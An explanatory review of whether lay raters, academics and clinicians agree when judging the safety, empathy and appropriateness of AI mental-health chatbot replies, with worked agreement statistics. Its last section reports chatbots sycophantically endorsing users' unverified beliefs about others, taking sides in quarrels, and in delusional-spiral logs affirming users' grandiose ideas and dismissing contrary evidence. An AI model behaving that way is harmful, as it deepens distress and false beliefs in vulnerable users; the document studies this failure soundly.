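# Can evaluators without clinical training judge the safety and quality of AI mental-health support?

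## What is being judged, by whom, and how is agreement measured?

AI mental-health support is emotional or psychological help that a person gets by talking with a computer program, usually in typed messages. Most such programs now run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, while others use an app designed for mental-health support. Examples of these apps in *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) include Woebot, which provided cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour), and Wysa, which checked users for symptoms of depression.

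More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a billion users, that rate would come to about 1.5 million people a week.

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) classes a supportive chatbot as an "intervention". This separates it from tools that assess people, for instance by screening their posts for depression, and from tools that summarise material for professionals. An intervention has to help people, which is harder to show than that its replies read well.

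People usually judge AI mental-health replies by reading and scoring them, and developers use the scores in several ways. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the safety of existing ones. The company also tests new models before release with evaluations it produced with clinicians. It publishes results too, reporting that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Ratings and expert criteria also go into benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), such as MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of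 leading models.

OpenAI also used lay opinion when it tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time. It reported that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. So a mistake that raters share can end up in a model's training, the test that should have caught it, and the public claim that the model is safe.

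### The qualities that raters score

Safety concerns whether a reply could lead to harm, for example by encouraging self-harm or missing a sign of danger. Appropriateness concerns whether the reply suits this person in their current state, by professional standards. Empathy is harder to define. The World Health Organization's definition, which Sanjeewa and colleagues recommend, combines understanding the patient's experiences and concerns, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. Only 5 of the 19 studies in their review defined empathy. "Quality" is even less precise and can mean fluency, usefulness or whether the rater liked the reply. Therapeutic impact is the effect of the support on the person's symptoms, behaviour or help-seeking over time.

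In an invented case, a man had a panic attack on a bus three weeks ago and has not taken a bus since. He tells a chatbot that he has to catch the bus to work tomorrow and is dreading it. The chatbot answers: "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you're dreading it. You don't have to put yourself through that. Could you ask a colleague for a lift until you feel ready?"

The reply does well on empathy because it names the man's feeling and treats it as understandable. It also does well on general quality because it is clear and its advice is specific and easy to follow. A rater looking for dangerous content will find none. But the reply fails on appropriateness because it advises him to avoid the bus. Avoiding a feared place brings relief tonight but tends to keep the fear going, which is why standard treatment for panic helps people return to such places step by step. A clinician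 would probably want the chatbot to help him plan a short ride. Nobody, including a clinician, can judge therapeutic impact from the transcript, since he may ignore the advice and catch the bus, or he may still be avoiding buses in the spring.

A brusque reply that gives a suicidal person the number of a crisis line could have the opposite profile: safe, and cold.

Studies do not always score these qualities separately. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes CounselBench, a study in which licensed professionals gave separate scores for safety, clinical appropriateness, effectiveness, factual accuracy and overall quality. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), "safety" includes following mental health guidelines as well as avoiding harmful suggestions, so the bus reply might lose marks for safety there but not elsewhere. *A clinically validated framework for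 auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated vulnerable users and had raters move a slider from "Safe and appropriate" to "Clearly harmful", which leaves it unclear where to place a reply that does no immediate harm but is still the wrong advice.

The problem extends beyond mental health. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies from across health care and found that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study. Before comparing two results, it helps to check the exact question the raters answered.

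Researchers seldom measure therapeutic impact, so when a developer calls a chatbot therapeutic, the evidence is usually someone's judgment of its text. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found 66 studies of general-purpose models in mental health care. Written cases or simulations were used in 37 and existing data in 22. Only 7 collected data as people used the models, and some of those did so in controlled interviews rather than ordinary care. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of mental-health systems, also found that very few had been evaluated with patients in real clinical settings.

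### The people who do the scoring

A lay rater has no clinical training. Examples include crowdworkers, whom researchers pay by the item, and members of the public. Users who score their own conversations are usually lay raters too, but they know how it felt to receive the reply, while a crowdworker reading a stranger's transcript has to guess. An academic rater is a student or researcher, often in psychology, who has studied the subject but has no clinical training or licence.

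Trained volunteers, such as those who staff crisis lines and peer-support services, have practical training and have often handled many real conversations, but they are not licensed to treat anyone. Doctors outside psychiatry have a medical licence, and family doctors see many patients with depression and anxiety, but they may know little about talking treatments. Clinicians here are people trained and licensed to treat mental-health problems: psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and licensed counsellors. People with lived experience have had a mental-health problem or received care for one, and they can belong to any of the other groups.

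Academic raters are the ones most easily mistaken for clinicians. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) were open about using them in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*. They took 25 conversations from ESConv, a public collection of emotional-support dialogues, and gathered six replies to each, one from the original human supporter and five from AI systems. Six people with a background in psychology scored the 150 replies on seven-point scales for fluency, identification of the user's needs, comfort, suggestions and overall liking. Overall, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.60 and GPT-4o 5.28 (both models are now old), against 4.42 for the human supporters. The paper reports that the language models significantly outperformed humans on all five scales. Its significance tests support this for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o's lead in fluency and suggestions was not significant.

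Bai and colleagues warned that because their raters were not trained counsellors or clinicians, the scores might not reflect professional standards, especially on the appropriateness of suggestions and therapeutic impact. They also reported that raters tended to give higher marks to replies that were long and looked comprehensive, which is how language models tend to write.

The rating scales are a somewhat more basic limitation than the raters' training. Raters scored suggestions on whether the reply offered specific and feasible actions, and scored the reply overall on whether they liked it. The bus reply would do well on both scales. A licensed psychologist who applied them literally might have to give it the same marks as a student would, because no item covered whether the advice suited the person. The items also could not measure what happened to the person afterwards.

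Other papers give their evaluators labels that suggest more expertise. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), the "professional annotators" responsible for ensuring clinical validity were two PhD candidates and a master's student. The three "clinical experts" in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* were "graduate-level or licensed professionals" with a background in psychiatry, so it is unclear how many could treat a patient. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) clearly states who was on its panel of six: two licensed counsellors, two PhD researchers and two people experienced in labelling mental-health data.

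*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that talk with adolescents, gives a fuller account of its clinicians' backgrounds. The twelve clinicians who helped design the test held licences across 13 US states and had 2 to 26 years of experience. The paper also lists the problems they had treated and the settings they had worked in.

### How often clinicians take part

In the older literature, mental health experts rarely evaluated these systems. Sanjeewa and colleagues searched for studies up to September 2023, so most of what they found predates today's chatbots. In 16 of their 19 studies, people evaluated the system. Thirteen of those relied on users alone, and mental health experts contributed to the other three. One panel consisted of three experts who had studied and practised psychology. Another, which rated the emotional relevance of replies, consisted of three men from a technical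 university with an average age of 21, none of them a native English speaker.

In the most recent broad count, Arnaout and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on mental health from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, covering the five years to November 2025. Half of the papers relied only on automatic measures, such as how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. Just over half had no human evaluation (the paper gives both 52% and 54%). Among the papers with human evaluation, 29% involved no mental health experts, so an expert took part in the evaluation in roughly a third of all the papers. The share with a licensed clinician may well be smaller, because papers use the word "expert" loosely. However, Arnaout and colleagues noticed that the most recent work increasingly involves clinical experts.

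It is hard to tell how many of the people who evaluate counselling chatbots are clinicians. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, reviewed 20 studies published between 2020 and May 2025, 18 of which included a human evaluation. The raters were mental-health professionals, trained researchers or "domain experts", and the review mostly groups them under "Human/Expert". The review could find no number of raters or participants for seven of the 18 studies. Few studies reported how they had trained their raters to use the scale, or how well the raters agreed.

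Health care at large looks quite different. Going by the panel types that Yang and colleagues list, 56 of their 71 studies used clinicians only. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of studies. Yang and colleagues left out papers whose main purpose was to develop or tune a model, and the ACL Anthology is full of such papers. My guess would be

 that a doctor who tests a finished product turns to colleagues for ratings, while an engineer who is still building one turns to students. Clinician-only panels have a weakness of their own. Yang and colleagues point to studies in which clinicians rated empathy or ease of understanding, on which patients may be the better judges.

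### Measuring agreement

Suppose a clinician and a lay rater read the same 100 replies. The clinician marks 20 as unsafe. The lay rater marks 14, including 10 of the clinician's 20.

| | Clinician: unsafe | Clinician: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater: unsafe | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Lay rater: safe | 10 | 76 | 86 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They gave the same verdict on 10 + 76 replies, so raw agreement is 86%. That is only six percentage points above the 80% agreement with the clinician that a lay rater would reach by marking every reply safe without reading any.

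Kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance, so the rater who marks everything safe gets 0. If the two raters had kept their own rates of "safe" and "unsafe" but assigned the labels at random, both would have said "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of replies and "safe" on 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8%, for a total of 71.6%. They actually agreed on 86%, which is 14.4 points higher out of a possible 28.4, so kappa is 14.4 / 28.4, or about 0.51.

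OpenAI reports that its expert clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A reader can't correct this figure for chance agreement without knowing what share of replies the clinicians marked undesirable. Agreement of 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.54 if they marked half the replies undesirable, but only 0.28 if they marked a fifth.

Kappa treats the two raters alike, while sensitivity and specificity take one of them, here the clinician, as the standard. Sensitivity is the share of replies the clinician judged unsafe that the lay rater also caught, 10 of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of replies the clinician judged safe that the lay rater left unmarked, 76 of 80, or 95%. For safety, the main concern is the 50% sensitivity, which is not apparent from the 86% agreement. Software classifiers can also combine high accuracy with low sensitivity.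 One in the review by Sanjeewa and colleagues, which detected users' objections during conversations, had an accuracy of 99.2% and a sensitivity of only 62.1%.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when unsafe replies are rare. If the lay rater is as accurate as before but the clinician finds only 20 unsafe replies in 1,000, the lay rater catches 10 of them and wrongly marks 49 safe replies as unsafe. Raw agreement rises to 94% while kappa falls to about 0.23, and the clinician would call only 10 of the 59 marked replies unsafe. A kappa measured on hand-picked difficult conversations therefore does not apply to everyday traffic.

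Many studies use graded scales, and weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated setting for testing AI in psychiatric encounters, crowdworkers and specialists used a scale from 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa was 0.904, which is very high, but they gave the same score only 62.5% of the time. The average error was 0.375 of a point, so when scores differed, it was typically by one point. Whether this agreement is good enough depends on which score is the cutoff for an acceptable reply.

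The other common statistic for graded scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores vary partly because some replies are better than others, partly because some raters are stricter, and partly because raters are inconsistent. The ICC is the share of this variation that comes from differences between the replies. If one rater always scores two points lower than another, an ICC that counts strictness as disagreement will fall, but the correlation between their scores will still be perfect. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports correlations after subtracting each rater's own average. These correlations show whether raters order the replies alike, but the subtraction removes any difference over how many replies are unsafe.

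An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of a panel. The panel's ICC is higher because differences between individual raters partly cancel out. If the ICC for one rater is 0.5, the average of four such raters has an ICC of 0.8. The ICC also falls when the replies being rated are very similar, so a low ICC doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

None of these numbers measures whether the raters are right. In the table above, the lay rater's sensitivity is 50% only because the clinician is the standard. If the lay rater were the standard, the clinician's sensitivity would be 10 of 14, or 71%. Raters with the same background can also share a blind spot. Three people who all admired the bus reply would agree perfectly and all be wrong. The three students in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* reached a kappa of 0.61, which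 is respectable for judgements of this kind, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of a safety test called VERA-MH, checked how consistently experienced clinicians applied a rubric (written scoring criteria) before using their ratings as the reference for an AI judge. This check matters because even psychiatrists can agree poorly with one another about the same reply.

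## Do lay raters recognise good emotional support?

Empathy ought to be the easiest quality for lay raters to judge, since most people have comforted a friend and know how it feels not to be listened to. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) tests this by comparing how experts, crowdworkers and language models scored the same 200 text conversations. In each conversation, one person describes a personal trouble and a stranger tries to help.

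Kumar and colleagues used 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework (a set of questions for raters), and the four frameworks have 21 questions, or components, in all. Empathetic Dialogues has three, on whether the replies show understanding, stay on topic and read easily. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) developed EPITOME for online peer support in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It also has three, on whether the reply expresses warmth, communicates an understanding of the person's feelings, and explores them further. Perceived Empathy has nine, and in six of them the rater predicts how the reply would make the person feel, for instance understood or cared for. Lend an Ear, Kumar and colleagues' own framework, has six. Three cover good habits (validating emotions, paraphrasing to show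 understanding, encouraging the person to say more) and three cover faults (giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions).

The supporters were all human, so the study is about recognising empathy in general, not chatbots. In the Lend an Ear conversations, a language model played the person in trouble.

The three experts were co-authors of the paper, and none was a clinician. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Their scores therefore show what communication scholars consider good support, and a clinician's standard could differ. For example, Lend an Ear counts unsolicited advice as a fault, but someone who describes a suicide plan needs to hear about a crisis line even if they didn't ask.

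The experts agreed with one another at a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across the components. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model in the main analysis, reached 0.60 with the experts' median score. The preprint gives crowdworkers' agreement with experts as 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion, and its table of all 21 components supports 0.33. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) have since published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and that version is the one to check before quoting the figure.

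### Inflated ratings

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Three components count faults, so a higher score on those is harsher. Crowdworkers were therefore more generous on at least 15 of the other 18. On EPITOME, for example, crowdworkers found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of conversations, while the experts found one in 20%.

Crowdworkers' generosity alone probably doesn't explain the low kappa. With the weighting that Kumar and colleagues used, kappa falls when two raters order the replies differently and also when one of them scores higher on average. If both spread their scores equally widely, kappa equals 2r / (2 + g²), where r is the correlation between their scores and g is the gap between their averages in standard deviations. If crowdworkers ordered the replies exactly as the experts did (r = 1) but scored each one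 a standard deviation higher, kappa would still be 0.67. Lowering it to 0.33 would take a gap of two standard deviations, which is very large. So crowdworkers very likely disagreed with the experts about which replies were better, as well as about how good they were.

Some disagreements were complete reversals. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way. The 48% figure slightly overstates the problem, because one dissenter is enough for a conversation to count. A typical conversation had three crowdworkers, and if they judged independently, each would need only about a one-in-five chance of making the mistake to produce that figure.

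In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissing emotions because it treats the person's own trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but another marked it as validating emotions, a third as demonstrating understanding and a fourth as encouraging elaboration.

Validation and understanding are plausible readings. Hearing that other people feel the same way can be a comfort, and Kumar and colleagues recommend a similar line, "We all need help sometimes", in the guide they wrote for their language models. But in the guide, that line follows a sentence about what this particular person is feeling. The experts found no demonstration of understanding anywhere in the real conversation, so nothing softened the "we all". A rater who looks at the sentence by itself could easily miss this. The fourth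 reading is harder to defend, since the line contains no question.

### Visible acts and inferred ones

Crowdworkers agreed with the experts more on some components than on others. The table gives the median kappa between pairs of experts, then the kappa between crowdworkers and the experts' median score.

| Component | Framework | Experts with one another | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
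| Expresses warmth or concern | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Explores the person's experiences | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Communicates understanding | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Gives practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 |
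| Dismisses emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Crowdworkers were fairly good at spotting questions, which are easy to identify. They were much worse at judging whether a supporter had understood, which takes some inference about two people's states of mind, and worst at noticing dismissal. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that they also often miss endorsement.

The pattern has exceptions. Advice is about as visible as a question, yet crowdworkers reached only 0.34 on it. And on warmth they agreed with the experts' median score better than the experts agreed with one another. (This is possible because the median of three people is steadier than any one of them.)

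Part of the problem is the questions. Agreement among the experts was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicates understanding, so a crowdworker who disagrees with them on that question isn't clearly wrong. Matthew Groh, a co-author, similarly says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that AI judges "are only as reliable as the framework is".

### Good intentions, low effort or an unfamiliar rubric

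Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers give supporters credit for good intentions, which would explain why crowdworkers' scores lean upwards. Nobody has tested this directly, but a later experiment by largely the same team shows people confusing what they meant to express with what they wrote. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a language model playing someone in trouble, then rated themselves. In 87% of these self-ratings, people said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much". An AI judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The self-ratings had almost no relation to the judge's scores, so the gap was more than a uniform upward bias.

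Another possible explanation is that crowdworkers skim, though this doesn't fit the EPITOME data very well. Sharma and colleagues hired eight crowdworkers through Upwork, a freelancing site, who agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.69, which people don't reach by skimming. The larger and more anonymous crowds who rated the other three datasets may still have skimmed.

The last explanation, that crowdworkers don't know the theory behind the frameworks, has some support. The language models received a long guide based on communication research, plus three expert-scored examples for each dataset, while most crowdworkers got much less help. But crowdworkers never got above 0.20 on any of the six Perceived Empathy questions about feelings, which need no theory because they ask in everyday words whether the person would feel, for example, accepted or seen.

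Sharma and colleagues trained each crowdworker with 30 to 60 minutes of phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not close the gap between crowdworkers and experts. They cite the question about exploring the person's experiences, on which agreement was 0.51 between trained crowdworkers and experts, but 0.76 among the experts. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main problem.

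That conclusion seems too strong. On the other two EPITOME questions, the trained crowdworkers agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed among themselves. Their three kappas were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, compared with a median of about 0.26 for the 18 components in the other frameworks. Training may have helped, but EPITOME also has a simpler, three-level scale, and no one compared trained with untrained raters on the same conversations.

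It is also unclear who was right when the two groups differed on EPITOME, because the experts had only a brief overview of it before they started. In one case, a crowdworker cited "I reconnected with an old friend" as a strong sign of understanding. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an error because the phrase doesn't directly communicate feelings. But Sharma and colleagues' definition of a strong expression of understanding includes describing a similar experience of one's own, so the crowdworker may have been following the rubric.

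Averaging several crowdworkers' scores did not close the gap either. On Lend an Ear, the crowdworkers' mean score agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Averaging can't remove generous scoring that the raters have in common, and each mean came from only three raters.

Asking raters to compare conversations seems to work better than asking for scores. In a second part of the 2026 experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 untrained raters ten pairs of conversations each and asked which one in each pair would make a person feel more heard. Generous scoring can't distort this comparison because raters must choose one conversation over the other. An AI judge had already given each conversation a total score from −12 to 12, based on the six Lend an Ear components. When the totals differed by one point, raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time,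 no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten.

Each conversation appeared in about 20 comparisons, and the lay raters' overall ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the AI judge's. The main limitation is that the raters were compared with an AI judge rather than with clinicians or other experts. Still, lay raters can apparently put conversations in a sensible order if the differences are large and each conversation is compared many times. They may be less reliable when a developer compares two versions of a good chatbot, because the differences are often small.

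### What the person seeking support felt

The comparisons so far have used expert ratings as the standard. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their troubles also reported how the reply made them feel, for six of the nine components. Crowdworkers agreed with these reports more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

The crowdworkers may have been right, since a person is the best authority on whether they felt understood, and perhaps the experts were scoring how well a reply followed the theory. Kumar and colleagues raise another possibility, that support-seekers and crowdworkers are both too polite. The support-seekers mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale, so other generous raters would give similar scores.

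Shared generosity alone can't produce a kappa of 0.33, because if both sets of scores were high but unrelated, r and kappa would both be 0. Crowdworkers must have picked up something about how people felt, unless the same replies prompted both groups to be polite. But generosity could explain why the experts did worse. If the experts tracked people's feelings as well as the crowdworkers did (r = 0.33) but scored two standard deviations lower, the formula for kappa would give 0.11. Correlations ignore the gap in averages, so they would show whether the experts tracked feelings less well or mainly scored lower.

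Research on patients gives some support to the first reading. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found a correlation of only 0.12 between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinician's empathy. Only the patients' ratings correlated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being, which may be partly because patients reported those outcomes themselves. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted the success of psychotherapy better than therapists' or observers' ratings did.

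*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) argues that lay raters suit the task better than clinicians because patients are the ones who perceive the empathy. But crowdworkers, like clinicians, are only observers. They can stand in for patients only to the extent that they agree with them, and a kappa of 0.33 indicates limited agreement.

Readers who imagine themselves as the recipient don't necessarily prefer replies from professionals. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people imagined facing verbal harassment and rated replies from GPT-4o, mental-health professionals and people without training. On emotional validation, the professionals averaged 4.07 and the untrained people 4.38, a small but significant difference, while GPT-4o averaged 5.25. The two human groups did not differ significantly on perspective-taking or on help with what to do next. Lay readers may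 overlook what professionals do well, or the professionals may actually have offered less validation, which the paper attributes to professional norms that favour understanding and problem-solving.

### Psychiatrists and volunteers on the same answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had both clinicians and lay people rate the empathy of eight chatbots in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*. Each chatbot answered 48 common questions about mental health. Two psychiatrists and two volunteers with no medical background scored the empathy of every answer from 1 to 5, with the volunteers judging from the viewpoint of a potential user. A third member of each group helped settle disagreements. The raters did not know which chatbot had written an answer. The table shows the share of answers that scored 4 or 5.

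| Model | Psychiatrists | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Think | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The volunteers were stricter this time, giving high scores to 12% of all answers, compared with 28% for the psychiatrists. They gave high scores less often than the psychiatrists did for seven of the models and equally often for Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think.

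The psychiatrists and volunteers agreed more on the models' rankings than on their scores. Both groups had the same top three, but they reversed the order of the first two, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, whose scores did not differ significantly within either group. The psychiatrists ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think last, while the volunteers ranked it joint fourth. That difference means little, because the volunteers gave each of the bottom five models at most four high scores out of 48. A developer looking for the most empathic model would therefore pick Gemini 3.0 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 using either group's ratings. But the share of Gemini's answers it could advertise as highly empathic would be twice as large if it used the psychiatrists' ratings.

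Wang and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists give more weight to suitable reassurance and professional boundaries, and the public more to warmth. This is a guess, because they did not ask the raters for reasons. The difference may also come from the material, since Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers read messages from people who were trying to be kind, while these volunteers read a chatbot's answers to factual questions, which may show less goodwill. The simplest explanation is chance, because each group had only two main raters, and one strict volunteer or one lenient psychiatrist could account for much of the difference.

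## Do lay raters notice when a warm reply agrees too readily?

In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot that her sister didn't ring on her birthday. "She did it on purpose," she writes. "She's never cared about me." The chatbot answers: "How hurtful, to wait all day for a call that never came. She knew what day it was and chose not to ring. I'd stop making the effort with her too."

The reply's first sentence acknowledges a feeling, which is appropriate whatever the sister was doing that day. The second endorses an interpretation the chatbot can't check, since the sister may have been ill or forgotten. In the last sentence, the chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel without having heard the sister's. It could have kept the first sentence and then asked whether the sister usually rings. That reply would be just as kind, without assuming why she didn't ring.

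Much of the research on this problem calls it sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The term is broader than endorsement, since it also covers overpraising a poem or dropping a correct answer when a user objects.

### Why clinicians care

Endorsement can contribute to co-rumination, in which two people go over a bad experience together, agree about how bad it was and end up more upset. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Escalates Distress*, take the idea from psychologist Amanda Rose, who described it in children's friendships in 2002. Co-rumination looks supportive but is associated with poorer mental health.

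Endorsement can also harden a belief. A therapist using cognitive behavioural therapy would treat "she's never cared about me" as a guess to test against the evidence, and a chatbot that states it as fact removes the reason to test it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents extreme cases. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed contrary evidence. The study also counts reflective summaries, which made up 36.3% of messages, as sycophantic. Yet restating what someone has said is an ordinary counselling technique, and Kumar and colleagues' framework scores it favourably as a sign of understanding. Whether a summary is good listening depends on what the chatbot adds to it.

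A reply that agrees too readily can also harm people outside the conversation. If the woman stops ringing her sister, the sister never gets to explain, and the woman may lose someone who would have helped her through a bad month.

### Nine behaviours and three personas

*What Users Cannot See*, the September 2026 revision of a paper by Chi and colleagues, contains the most direct test of whether lay raters notice endorsement. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write three replies to each of 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. They gave the model no special instruction for one reply, told it that it was the poster's close friend for another, and told it that it was the poster's licensed therapist for the third.

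Two other models, Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the resulting 9,000 or so replies for nine behaviours. They marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. A factor analysis, which finds scores that tend to rise and fall together, sorted the nine behaviours into three groups.

| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Acknowledges the feeling, without judging facts or blame |
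| Soothe | Esteem support | Tells the person that they are valued |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms and steadies the person |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another way to see what happened |
| Reframe | Psychoeducational framing | Explains a general psychological pattern |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Disputes the person's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | States a guess about motives or the future as fact |
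| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the person about who is to blame |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotional temperature |

The rubric separates validation from appraisal endorsement by what the reply asserts. "It makes sense to feel frustrated" is validation, while "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsement because it presents another person's attitude as a known fact. Endorse scores correlated at only 0.04 with Soothe scores, so a developer who measures only warmth learns almost nothing about endorsement.

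The friend persona endorsed more of what users said, mostly by agreeing with them about other people's motives and who was to blame. It used little heated language in doing so, so its replies could still sound supportive.

Two annotators with clinical training and 94 lay raters also judged a sample of the replies. The annotators confirmed endorsement in 30 replies, and a majority of lay raters spotted it in 18 of these, a sensitivity of 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). Specificity was 86%. The lay majorities missed many endorsing replies but did better than guessing, since they marked endorsing replies about four times as often as the others.

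Individual lay raters were much less reliable than the majority vote. Their ICC on Endorse was 0.08, so very little of the variation in their scores came from differences between the replies. If that figure describes a single rater, about 46 raters would have to be averaged to reach an ICC of 0.8. The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the replies differed in how much they endorsed.

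### How good is the standard?

The two trained annotators agreed on Endorse at a kappa of only 0.40, and errors in their verdicts would make the lay raters look worse than they are. Suppose six of the 30 replies didn't really endorse anything, and lay raters marked those six at the same 14% rate as other harmless replies. They would have marked about one of the six and caught 17 of the 24 real cases, or 71%.

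The averaged lay scores agreed with the averaged expert scores at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the lay raters, because averages are steadier than single scores. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that experts see endorsement plainly and lay people don't. Both experts came from a counselling programme, and experienced, licensed clinicians might agree more closely or use a different threshold for endorsement.

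An AI judge appeared to do better in the May version of the paper. GPT-5.3 agreed with two PhD researchers in psychology at a kappa of 0.81 on the three Endorse behaviours combined, but with lay raters at only 0.22. However, the researchers scored just 20 replies, and GPT-5.3 was grading its own writing. Chi and colleagues later had Qwen3.8 Max independently score about 9,000 of GPT-5.3's replies. The two models agreed at 0.78 overall, closely on blame (0.85), less on whether a reply stated a guess as fact (0.62) and least on emotional amplification (0.52). Bias towards its own replies is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.3's scores, though both models could still be wrong in the same way.

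A more basic difficulty is that endorsement is sometimes right. The AI judges were told to describe what a reply does, not to judge whether it was the right thing to say. If a woman writes that her partner hit her and the chatbot tells her that he was completely wrong, the reply scores 3 out of 4 on moral concordance, yet few clinicians would want the chatbot to stay neutral. A lay rater who sees nothing wrong with this reply has missed an endorsement under the rubric but may be right that the reply was appropriate. The 60% figure is therefore a rate for detecting endorsement in general, and the rate for detecting harmful endorsement could be higher or lower.

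The experts also judged single replies. A therapist who knew that the sister had ignored the last five birthdays might find the chatbot's second sentence reasonable, while one who had heard the user make the same complaint about everyone in the family might worry more. Chi and colleagues did not follow any users, so they can't say whether the replies that endorsed the user's view left anyone worse off.

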